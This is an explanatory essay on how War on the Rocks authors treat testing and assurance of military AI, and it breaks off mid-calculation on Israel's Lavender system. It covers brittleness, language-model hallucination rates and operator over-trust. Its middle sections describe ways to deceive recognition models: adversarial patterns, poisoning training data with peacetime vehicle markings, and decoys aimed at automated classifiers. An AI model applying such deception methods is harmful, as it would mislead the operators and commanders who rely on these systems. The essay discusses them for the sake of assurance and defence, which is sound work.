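# War on the Rocks on testing, reliability and assurance of military AI

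## What the essays are and what testing a military system involves

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes commentary on strategy, defence and foreign affairs. Since 2019 it has published essays on how to know whether a military artificial intelligence system will work before soldiers depend on it. The authors include serving officers, former Pentagon officials, researchers and policy advocates. They disagree about who should judge whether a system is good enough, and about how much delay the armed forces can accept for testing.

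Metamorphic Media LLC, a private company, owns War on the Rocks. The site promotes its contributors' experience, which its *About* page names as the project's guiding principle. The page lists people who have commanded ships, led patrols and negotiated treaties, alongside scholars of war. The editors say they impose no conclusions on authors, so each essay represents only its author's view.

War on the Rocks has a rejection rate of about 95 per cent, according to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. Writers first send a pitch, which the *Writer portal* limits to 200 words, and must explain how their career qualifies them to write on the subject. Editors often send the full draft to an outside specialist. Finished pieces run from 800 to 2,500 words and use hyperlinks instead of footnotes. The editors refuse AI-written text.

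In its guidelines, War on the Rocks excludes journalistic reporting and articles built on survey experiments, and tells authors to prescribe as well as describe. Essays on military AI therefore rarely contain new measurements. Authors usually take their figures from linked reports, add their professional judgement and end with a recommendation to Congress or the Pentagon. Specialist reviewers can catch mistakes in an essay, but their review does not replace a trial of the system.

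Two ventures brought in much of the writing on AI. In July 2019 the leaders of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to advise the government, used the site to ask for help. *In Search of Ideas* (Work and Schmidt, 2019) posed questions on subjects ranging from the character of future war to hiring, including what would make the public, users, commanders and allies trust AI systems. It promised that commission staff would read every article published in response. RAND (2020), a non-profit research organisation, reported that ten essays by its researchers had been accepted.

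The other venture is Cogs of War, a section on defence technology and industry that the site's founder launched in June 2025. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, supports it financially. In *Introducing Cogs of War*, Evans (2025) wrote that War on the Rocks keeps "ultimate editorial control". Despite the sponsorship, one of the section's main essays on testing argues for more independent scrutiny of new weapons, which would add to contractors' burdens.

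### The main essays and their authors

Waltzman and Szayna (2019) wrote the earliest of the main essays, *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, in response to the commission's call. They urged the Pentagon to deal with the ways an enemy can deceive AI systems before fielding those systems. Both worked at RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, and their proposals included more public money for research.

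*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, March 2023) argues that militaries should train and monitor operators, because people often trust software more than they should. The essay praises the measured approach of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, where Christianson, an Air Force colonel, was about to become vice commander.

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) objected to deep cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. Douglas Schmidt (a computer scientist, not the Eric Schmidt of the commission) and Nickolas Guertin were the office's last two directors, as they disclose near the top of the essay. They know the office's work very well, but they also have a strong reason to defend it.

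Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, wrote a series of four essays between October and December 2025. Plummer works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit advocacy group in Washington. The first essay, *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (Plummer, 2025), is about who should decide what counts as "trustworthy" AI. In the second, *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer argued that operators should decide. The third is about competition short of war. In the fourth, *The Case for Caution*, Plummer warned against reorganising the armed forces around AI too soon.

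In the most recent essay, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is adopting new models faster than it can evaluate them. Kane, a fellow of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, previously spent nine years at the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Chaudhry leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI.

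These ties help in deciding which claims need outside support, though none of them makes a claim false. A former director's account of how the test office works is good evidence, but the same person's opinion that the office is underfunded needs a second view from someone with less at stake.

War on the Rocks has also published fiction on the subject. In 2023 it ran four excerpts from a book by Benjamin Jensen, Christopher Whyte and Scott Cuomo, each following the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, on a commute to the Pentagon in 2040. The first, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, imagines a military with plenty of new ideas and a bureaucracy that stifles them. In *Part II*, the military has money and experimental units, but officers use them to perfect old ways of fighting. *Part III* combines both failures, and adoption succeeds only in *Part IV*. The plots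 draw on history, including France's failed and Britain's successful work on radar before the Second World War.

The stories are fiction, including a scene in *Part III* where a marine slips past an automated sentry by holding a tortoise shell in front of his face, so they give no evidence about how well any system performs. They are useful because Jensen and his co-authors mostly worry about a military that changes too little, whereas most of the main essays warn about one that fields systems before it understands them.

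### One drone, from prototype to fielding

Test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV, means measuring how a system performs and checking that it meets its specification and suits its purpose. For example, the Army might order a small reconnaissance drone whose software must pick out armoured vehicles in the camera picture. Verification means checking the drone against the written requirement, which might be to recognise nine in ten tanks at a kilometre in daylight. Validation means checking that the drone helps a unit find the enemy. If the enemy moves only at night, the drone can meet every requirement in its contract and still be useless. The aim of TEVV is assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what it should in the conditions its users will face.

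The example is realistic. Steckler (2026) used autonomous drones as a case study in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* and listed testing requirements as one of eight bottlenecks to military adoption of AI.

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers can still change the design. The programme office, the team that manages the purchase, writes a master plan that sets performance thresholds and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue. The manufacturer and government engineers then look for faults, often on prototypes. They test the camera, the radio and the recognition software separately and then together, and later check drones from the production line. A drone that misses its thresholds goes back to the designers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this sequence for aircraft at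 the Department of the Air Force (DAF).

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone. *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of US law that governs the military, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A platoon might fly production models against vehicles that hide, move and jam the radio link. Testers would record whether the platoon found more of the enemy, how often the drone broke down, and whether tired operators could make sense of the screen. If the drone fails, it goes back to developmental testing. Each military service has its own independent agency for operational tests, according to AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations*.

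If the drone passes, the service can field it. The Air Force declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use a new system effectively, and full capability may follow years later. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a further step for large programmes. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the secretary of defence and to Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Until then, the Pentagon may commit to only a limited number of the weapons, in many cases a tenth of the planned total.

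The report is advisory, so the secretary can order full production despite serious deficiencies, and Congress can pay for it, as happened with the F-35 fighter. If the department fields a system before the report is ready, *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires the director to report as soon as practicable afterwards.

### Why Congress wanted an independent office

Congress created the director's post in 1983, after a series of embarrassments. POGO cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat with deadly results, and the failures of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. Officials who have spent years buying a weapon have strong reason to want it to pass its tests, so Congress sought to protect operational testing from the procurement bureaucracy's influence, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*.

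The statute protects the director's independence in several ways. The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can take concerns directly to the secretary without anyone else's approval, and is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition. The director may also advise on developmental testing but may not be given responsibility for it. Someone who had helped fix the drone's early faults would be poorly placed to judge the finished product.

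The office mostly supervises testing by approving test plans, confirming that the services carried out the tests and making its own assessment of the results. Some military AI can fall outside its oversight, which is compulsory only for programmes above a cost threshold and those the Pentagon designates as major, though the director may add others. A cheap drone could therefore go into service without the office ever examining it. Software can also enter service without following the usual route. The National Academies found that the Air Force's few examples of AI in major programmes, such as Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting and intelligence programme, were additions to systems already in the field.

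### What changes when a system learns from data

The old sequence works best when testers can say in advance what a system should do, and when the system stays the same afterwards. Conventional software nearly meets both conditions. Suppose the drone recognised vehicles by a rule an engineer had written, which labelled an object a tank if it was longer than five metres and had a hot engine at the rear. A tester could read the rule and try objects just above and below five metres, where the label changes. If the drone mislabelled a bus, the engineer could find the faulty line and correct it.

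In machine learning, developers use examples instead of writing rules. They gather thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until its labels match the human ones. A model trained to recognise tanks may depend on the turret and tracks, or on mud if most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud. Waltzman and Szayna regard this as the technology's core weakness, because operators may know what developers meant a system to learn but "simply cannot be sure" what it did learn.

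Testers must therefore infer a great deal from samples. If the model labels 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures correctly, its true accuracy on pictures of that kind is probably between about 93.5 and 96 per cent. If only 20 of those pictures show snow and the model gets 19 of them right, its score in snow is also 95 per cent, but its true accuracy there could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. The test gives no direct information about types of scene missing from the sample. Weapons testers have always worked from samples, since nobody can fire every missile in every kind of weather. Engineers can use physics to reason from the conditions in which they tested a missile to those in which they did not, but they have much weaker grounds for doing this with a learned model.

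The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. It proposed a continuous cycle in which the drone records sensor data, engineers watch for a drop in performance, developers retrain the model, and testers check the new version on both the new scenes and the old ones. That cycle does not fit a process with one developmental phase, one operational phase and an end point. The committee concluded that the Air Force's test method, which had worked well for some 70 years, fails when applied to AI, and that the service had no standard, repeatable replacement. Commercial tools for this work often assume a fast, constant data link, which a unit near the front may not have.

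The drone's model only assigns each picture a label from a fixed list, so testers can compare the labels with the truth and count missed tanks and false alarms. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, draft an order or rank a list of targets. Many of these tasks have no single correct answer, and a small change in the wording of a request can change the reply. Testers have to choose a particular use before they can design a realistic trial, and success at summarising reports is poor evidence that a model can rank targets well.

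Kane and Chaudhry say that narrow systems do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. They are right about the range of tasks, but the claim that narrow systems stay fixed is too simple, because the National Academies committee expects recognition models to need frequent retraining. A firmer difference is that the Pentagon buys its most capable language models from commercial developers, who release new versions every few months on their own schedule.

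One operator may depend on both recognition models and language models. Maven began with software that recognised objects in drone video. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command has since used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven's main platform to generate and prioritise targets in a 2026 air campaign. If a recognition model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and a language model then ranks it as an urgent target, testing each model separately may not show how often the combined system makes that error.

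## Why a model that passes its tests can fail in combat

### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers fly the reconnaissance drone past a tank again and again, and its software finds the tank every time. (The example is an illustration and comes from none of the essays.) They want to know how many flights would show that the software works at least 99 times in 100. If it succeeds with probability R on each flight, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The run has to be long enough that a drone no better than R would probably have failed at least once. If C is the level of confidence the testers want, they need Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which rearranges to:

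n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 298.1, so the drone must complete 299 flights without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need 473 flights in total to support the same claim. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability takes 2,995 flawless flights.

This arithmetic holds only if wartime use resembles the test. Flying past one parked tank 299 times on a clear afternoon is closer to one trial than to 299. Suppose the drone finds 99 in 100 tanks in clear air but only half of those behind smoke. If a fifth of the tanks it meets in war are behind smoke, it will miss about 11 in 100. The system also has to stay the same. If developers retrain the model after the last flight, the test results strictly apply only to the old version.

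An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions in which the software has to work. If one out of a hundred ways of hiding a tank defeats the software, and the enemy discovers it, every tank crew can use it. The drone's 99 per cent score, though accurate for the test, would then be almost useless to a commander.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a model's tendency to fail sharply when conditions differ from those it was trained and tested on. In December 2025 Plummer cited it as a main reason not to redesign the armed forces around AI yet. Autonomous systems need accurate sensors and clean data, and neither is guaranteed in battle. Plummer also rejected the argument that the Pentagon must be behind because businesses have adopted AI quickly. Companies mostly use it where data is plentiful and a failure wastes time or money.

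Plummer cites a test in which marines hid in a cardboard box and approached an "autonomous weapon system" undetected. Phil Root, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, told the story to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose retold it in January 2023 in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The system was part of Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads work with AI, which the agency was then testing with marines in California (DARPA, 2019).

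Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed marines who were hidden or moved differently.

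Plummer's retelling is wrong on one point. Root described a robot for spotting people near a squad, and nothing in the account suggests that it was armed. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. The story is good evidence that people without any technical knowledge can find a model's blind spots within a day, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a current sensor would miss a marine in a box.

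In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then switched to a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the story in its news round-up that December.

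The program's measured accuracy was 25 per cent, and the 90 per cent was its confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the two figures don't measure a fall in accuracy. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy worried him more than the low accuracy. A recognition model calculates its confidence from the same learned numbers that produce its label, so unfamiliar pictures can distort both. An operator who saw "90 per cent" on the screen would have had no warning that the model was usually wrong.

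Simpson blamed the training data. The usual fix is more varied data, but Defense One pointed out that the armed forces have trouble getting it. The Pentagon cannot film Chinese missile launchers from every angle, as a car company can film pedestrians. Developers therefore generate artificial images from real ones, but these help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will see.

Older automated weapons, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, have also had serious accidents, but engineers could trace those errors afterwards, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from Plummer's own organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Engineers can retrain a learned model on a scene it got wrong, but they may never find out which other scenes it gets wrong for the same reason.

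### Language models that make things up

A language model can produce plausible but false text, especially on subjects its training text contained little about. Researchers call this hallucination, or fabrication. Plummer listed it as a form of brittleness. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that "frontier" models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries and, when asked about things that do not exist, invent answers up to 94 per cent of the time.

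The figures come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and do not describe frontier models in 2026. *HalluLens* tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Ten had openly available weights, several of them small, and the other three were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The worst scores came from models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories.

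Kane and Chaudhry also changed what the percentages measure. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia and calculated the share of wrong answers among the questions a model tried to answer. Some models declined to answer more than half of them. The third column of figures below, calculated from Bang and colleagues' results, shows wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Accepted an invented species or medicine as real |
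|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 75% | 95% |

The low end of Kane and Chaudhry's range therefore comes from a model that answered about one question in eight wrongly and usually declined to answer. An analyst might find the refusals frustrating, but they are much safer than confident guesses. The 94 per cent (94.74 in the paper) is the share of made-up species and medicine names that one small model accepted. When the researchers invented businesses, events and products instead, the same model accepted 78 per cent of them, and GPT-4o accepted only 19 per cent.

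A model's error rate depends as much on the task as on the model. In these tests the models had to answer from memory, whereas an intelligence analyst would often give the model documents to work from. Bang and colleagues also reviewed another test, on summarising news articles, in which GPT-4o introduced unsupported material in 1.5 per cent of cases as of December 2024. Models did much worse when the documents contradicted one another or did not contain the answer, as is often the case with battlefield reports. A model can also repeat its source accurately and still be wrong. If it repeats last month's report of where an enemy battery was, the battery may have moved since, but Bang and colleagues would not count that error as a hallucination.

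Newer military tests have more mixed results, though none repeats the HalluLens measurements on current models. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) put four commercial models through the college's final oral examination early in 2026. All four passed, and live questioning revealed differences between them that general benchmarks had missed. The examination measures strategic thinking, so a pass is little guide to how often a model would invent a grid reference. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more relevant because it reports trials in which the tools were useful but still made things up.

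Kane and Chaudhry are right that reliability varies enormously by task. But their numbers are a poor estimate of how often the models now on Pentagon networks fabricate information, and are unsuitable for planning.

### Deceiving a model without hacking it

The failures so far occurred without an enemy, or with only a playful one. In 2019 Waltzman and Szayna argued that a capable enemy would look for such failures on purpose. Their essay opens with an American tank brigade whose drones mistake grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading its crews to shoot at their own side. This is based on a real incident in which people made the mistake and no computer vision was involved.

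They argue that a model may have flaws its operators do not know about, because operators cannot be sure what it has learned. An enemy can probe the system for these flaws, then arrange a scene that causes the model to make a mistake. The enemy does not have to break into a computer, because the sensor takes in the deceptive scene like any other. They cite an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a picture made a vision system label it a mousetrap.

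This creates a gap in computer security, because the standard definition of a breach involves unauthorised access, and a drone can photograph a misleading truck without anyone gaining such access. Waltzman and Szayna concluded that existing computer emergency teams lacked the expertise to deal with such attacks. They also criticised the Pentagon team behind Maven, calling it "an opportunity lost" that the team's mandate did not explicitly include detecting or countering deception.

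Researchers distinguish between evasion attacks and data poisoning. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters a deployed model's input to cause a mistake, much as camouflage deceives a human observer. In data poisoning, the enemy corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. Three Army Cyber Institute researchers, writing for the Modern War Institute, compared data poisoning to the phantom army that the Allies used to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings. In their hypothetical example, an enemy adds a distinctive marking to its armoured vehicles in peacetime, knowing that the other side is collecting pictures of them. The model learns to recognise the vehicles by the marking and misses them when they go to war without it.

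Poisoning is especially hard to detect in testing. If testers draw their test pictures from the same corrupted collection as the training pictures, the model will get them right and pass. Only pictures from an independent source could expose the problem, and the enemy may make those hard to get. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), an essay published by War on the Rocks, predicted that adversaries would limit their opponents' chances to collect genuine examples. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) treats data corruption as a possible military strategy in its own right.

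### How well deception works in the field

The weakest step in Waltzman and Szayna's argument is from the existence of a vulnerability to an enemy's ability to exploit it. Three years later, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tested part of that step in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

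In the team's computer experiments, an attacker with complete knowledge of a simple image model cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. The team then drove a Jeep around a desert site under a drone, using printed patterns meant to confuse three recognition models. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in digital form, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

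Military aircraft usually watch from much higher, and the team estimated that a useful pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule out hiding a moving truck this way. They also calculated that even if an attack worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which favours the defender because consecutive frames look nearly the same.

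Other sensors gave similar results. Reflective objects reduced a radar model's score from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56. With voice recordings, a sophisticated attack lowered speaker identification accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while simply degrading the audio lowered it to 32 per cent. The researchers thought attacks on speech systems were approaching practical use. They recommended combining several kinds of sensor, and cited as a warning Uber's fatal self-driving car accident in 2018, in which two of three sensor systems failed to identify a pedestrian correctly.

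This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with a printer can hide a tank, but weaker evidence against Waltzman and Szayna's argument, because Zhang and colleagues left out decoys and attacks through computer networks. The grenade flashes in the 2019 essay worked as decoys, since they made the brigade see an enemy that was not there. The RAND team also ran into ordinary brittleness, as one of its models often labelled the Jeep a building when no pattern was present.

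In 2026 Russian forces in Ukraine tried a cruder method, painting military trucks in bold stripes like the "dazzle" patterns on First World War ships. Todd Humphreys explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may not recognise a striped truck because its training data probably included none. Unlike RAND's patterns, the stripes cover the whole vehicle and do not depend on calculations about a particular model.

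It is unclear whether the zebra stripes painted on Russian military trucks work. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, reported widespread doubt, because human operators still take part in the key decisions and can see that a striped truck is a truck. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reported that the paint could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expected any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Once developers add striped trucks to the training data, the stripes may make the vehicles easier to find. The reports show that Russian units take machine vision seriously enough to repaint their trucks, but they do not include a count of trucks that survived because of the paint.

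*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) takes up the subject that the RAND team set aside. In January 2025, while serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have captured. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed soldiers coming out to check, and the Ukrainians learned who held the trench. Maurin argues that armies should now aim such tricks at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as at enemy commanders.

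A decoy can succeed by fooling analysts and software, or by using up their time before they reject it. Maurin measures success partly by cost. Russia mixes armed drones with unarmed ones that cost less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. This difference in cost can favour the attacker even if the defender eventually learns to spot the fakes.

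Maurin acknowledges that the trench episode fooled people, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also founded a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. Like the experts on striped trucks, Maurin expects novelty to matter most, because a model trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. The outcome will probably depend on whether one side can invent new deceptions faster than the other can notice them and retrain its models.

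### Remedies and what became of them

Waltzman and Szayna did not think anyone could remove these weaknesses completely. They first proposed that operators have a clear view of what the system is doing and be able to override it. They also wanted red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find faults before an enemy does. Plummer was still calling for red teams six years later. *The Case for Caution* proposes that Congress require security certification for every AI system the Pentagon buys, including tests against deception and electronic jamming. No system would enter a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, until an independent red team had tried to break it.

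Waltzman and Szayna also proposed confidential reporting of weaknesses, modelled on the emergency teams that the computer industry and governments set up after the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988. This would help units learn from each other's failures, but only if somebody notices the deception. When a drone misses a hidden vehicle, its output just shows an empty field. Zhang and colleagues identified this difficulty in noticing deception as a particular disadvantage for the defender.

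Formal verification, another of their proposals, uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every input in a defined range. Engineers might prove that small changes in brightness never alter a model's label for a given picture, but they cannot prove that the model recognises every tank, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like through smoke. Field trials are therefore still needed, even though the method can rule out particular failures.

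Continuous testing during operation addresses the problem most directly, since it checks the model against the conditions it meets, but it is far from routine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making repeated testing a permanent part of defence evaluation. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox and a team drawn from across the Pentagon to evaluate AI, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the department had missed the deadlines for both and established neither. The government's standards institute, which Waltzman and Szayna had hoped would help produce enforceable rules, had published only draft guidance on automated testing of language models.

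## How operators come to trust AI too much or too little

An override switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Trust calibration means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task warrants. If a reconnaissance drone often misses tanks behind smoke, a well-calibrated operator would on a clear day treat an empty screen as good evidence that no tanks are there, but would want a second look when there is smoke.

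An operator who relies too much on a drone's software might fire at a bus because the software labelled it a tank. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The operator might also do nothing because the software raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other information, even when the machine is wrong. The opposite failure is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a computer's good advice.

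Making a machine more accurate does not necessarily stop people from trusting it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) describes the same effect among engineers. Computer clocks fail only once or twice a decade, so programmers build no backup for them, and a failure can damage power grids and bank accounts. Google deliberately causes faults in its internal services so that its teams do not assume the services are perfect.

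Bellotti, who then ran engineering teams at a company selling AI to defence clients, also warned that a human supervisor is useless without the expertise to recognise a wrong answer. Intelligence analysts build that expertise through years of the routine work that the Pentagon most wants to automate.

### Lessons from cars and airliners

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt argued in 2023 that efforts to make military AI trustworthy had concentrated on the technology and neglected its users. They cited a survey in which 82 per cent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as they were excited about it. In practice, they wrote, people often put too much faith in new technology and take more risks with it once they believe it is safe.

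Christianson and colleagues draw their main evidence for this riskier behaviour from road safety. The economist Sam Peltzman found that new safety measures had not reduced the death rate from car accidents, and suggested that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. They add that the link later proved less clear-cut than Peltzman first concluded. This matters because a safety measure is still worth having if less careful driving cancels only part of its benefit.

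The essay's next example is Tesla's Autopilot, which the company says drivers must supervise. Some drivers fell asleep, and one put a dog in the driver's seat. The essay says Autopilot was involved in most crashes of cars using driver assistance or self-driving technology. But it does not say how many miles those cars drove, so the comparison cannot show that Tesla's drivers were more careless than others. The better evidence comes from studies showing that drivers pay much less attention once the system is on.

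The Boeing 737 Max is a weaker comparison. Its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a sensor, and two airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The authors concede that the software was not "true AI". More importantly, it was Boeing and the regulator who trusted the software too much, while the pilots were struggling against it when they crashed. The case is a good argument for independent certification, but it reveals little about how operators behave.

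Soldiers also differ from motorists in that they have training and commanders who can check their work, but they may have less time to decide and an enemy trying to fool them. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Ding (winter 2024/2025) cautions that lessons from airlines may not transfer, because airlines put safety first while armed forces must weigh it against fighting effectively.

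Christianson and colleagues propose three remedies. Militaries should teach operators about the machine's limits and about their own tendency to over-trust it. They should monitor operators as well as software, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew. They should also introduce AI gradually, starting in training. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, for instance, planned to start by using machine learning to speed up reprogramming aircraft software, which can take years.

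These proposals are sensible, but the essay cites no military trial of any of them. It praises the way aviators learn to trust their instruments, but training can also teach operators to trust a system too much, as the Army's did with its Patriot crews.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery but caused no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

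Patriot crews also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure. Ding's figure of 25 per cent includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft did the shooting. Neither percentage measures how often the software made mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a fatal error on one sortie in 20,000 would have caused two shootdowns.

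Kane and Chaudhry blame the batteries' largely automatic operation, which they say "conditioned operators to trust system outputs unconditionally". They cite a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence. The task force did find that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, but it listed this third. It listed first the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and second the lack of shared information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The task force also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

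In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the over-trust to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because the software was too brittle to handle ambiguous targets. But during the war, crews needed that mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was pleased with the results and grew complacent. Hawley advised caution in 1992, without effect.

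Commanders were already wary after the loss of the Tornado, so blind trust alone does not explain the F/A-18 shootdown. They had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired.

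Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in a software contract that Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, won in 1985. Raytheon used a "waterfall" process, moving in sequence from written requirements through design to testing. Users gave feedback near the end, when fundamental changes were no longer practical. Operational testers had discovered that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information.

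A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the task force's report showed the system had performed as designed. That is consistent with Ding's argument that the design did not suit the people who had to use it.

Kane and Chaudhry's explanation implies that operators need better training and more scepticism, while Ding's implies that engineers should consult operators before settling the design. Ding's explains the Tornado case better, because even a sceptical crew would have had only a minute to decide and poor identification data. But it does not explain why the Army chose to rely on the automatic mode years after fielding the Patriot, and against its own earlier guidance. Testers and exercises also exposed some of the faults before the war, so they went unfixed partly because fixing them was not a high enough priority.

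In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, or distrust of automated systems, because the crew rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. But Ding points out that the Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper. They reported the climbing airliner as descending. If they misread the display, the accident is poor evidence that they distrusted it.

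### Lavender and the 20-second check

Kane and Chaudhry's other main example is Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The details come from Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, which draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. At its peak it flagged 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list.

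If that error rate applied to the whole list, the number of people wrongly flagged would be:

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

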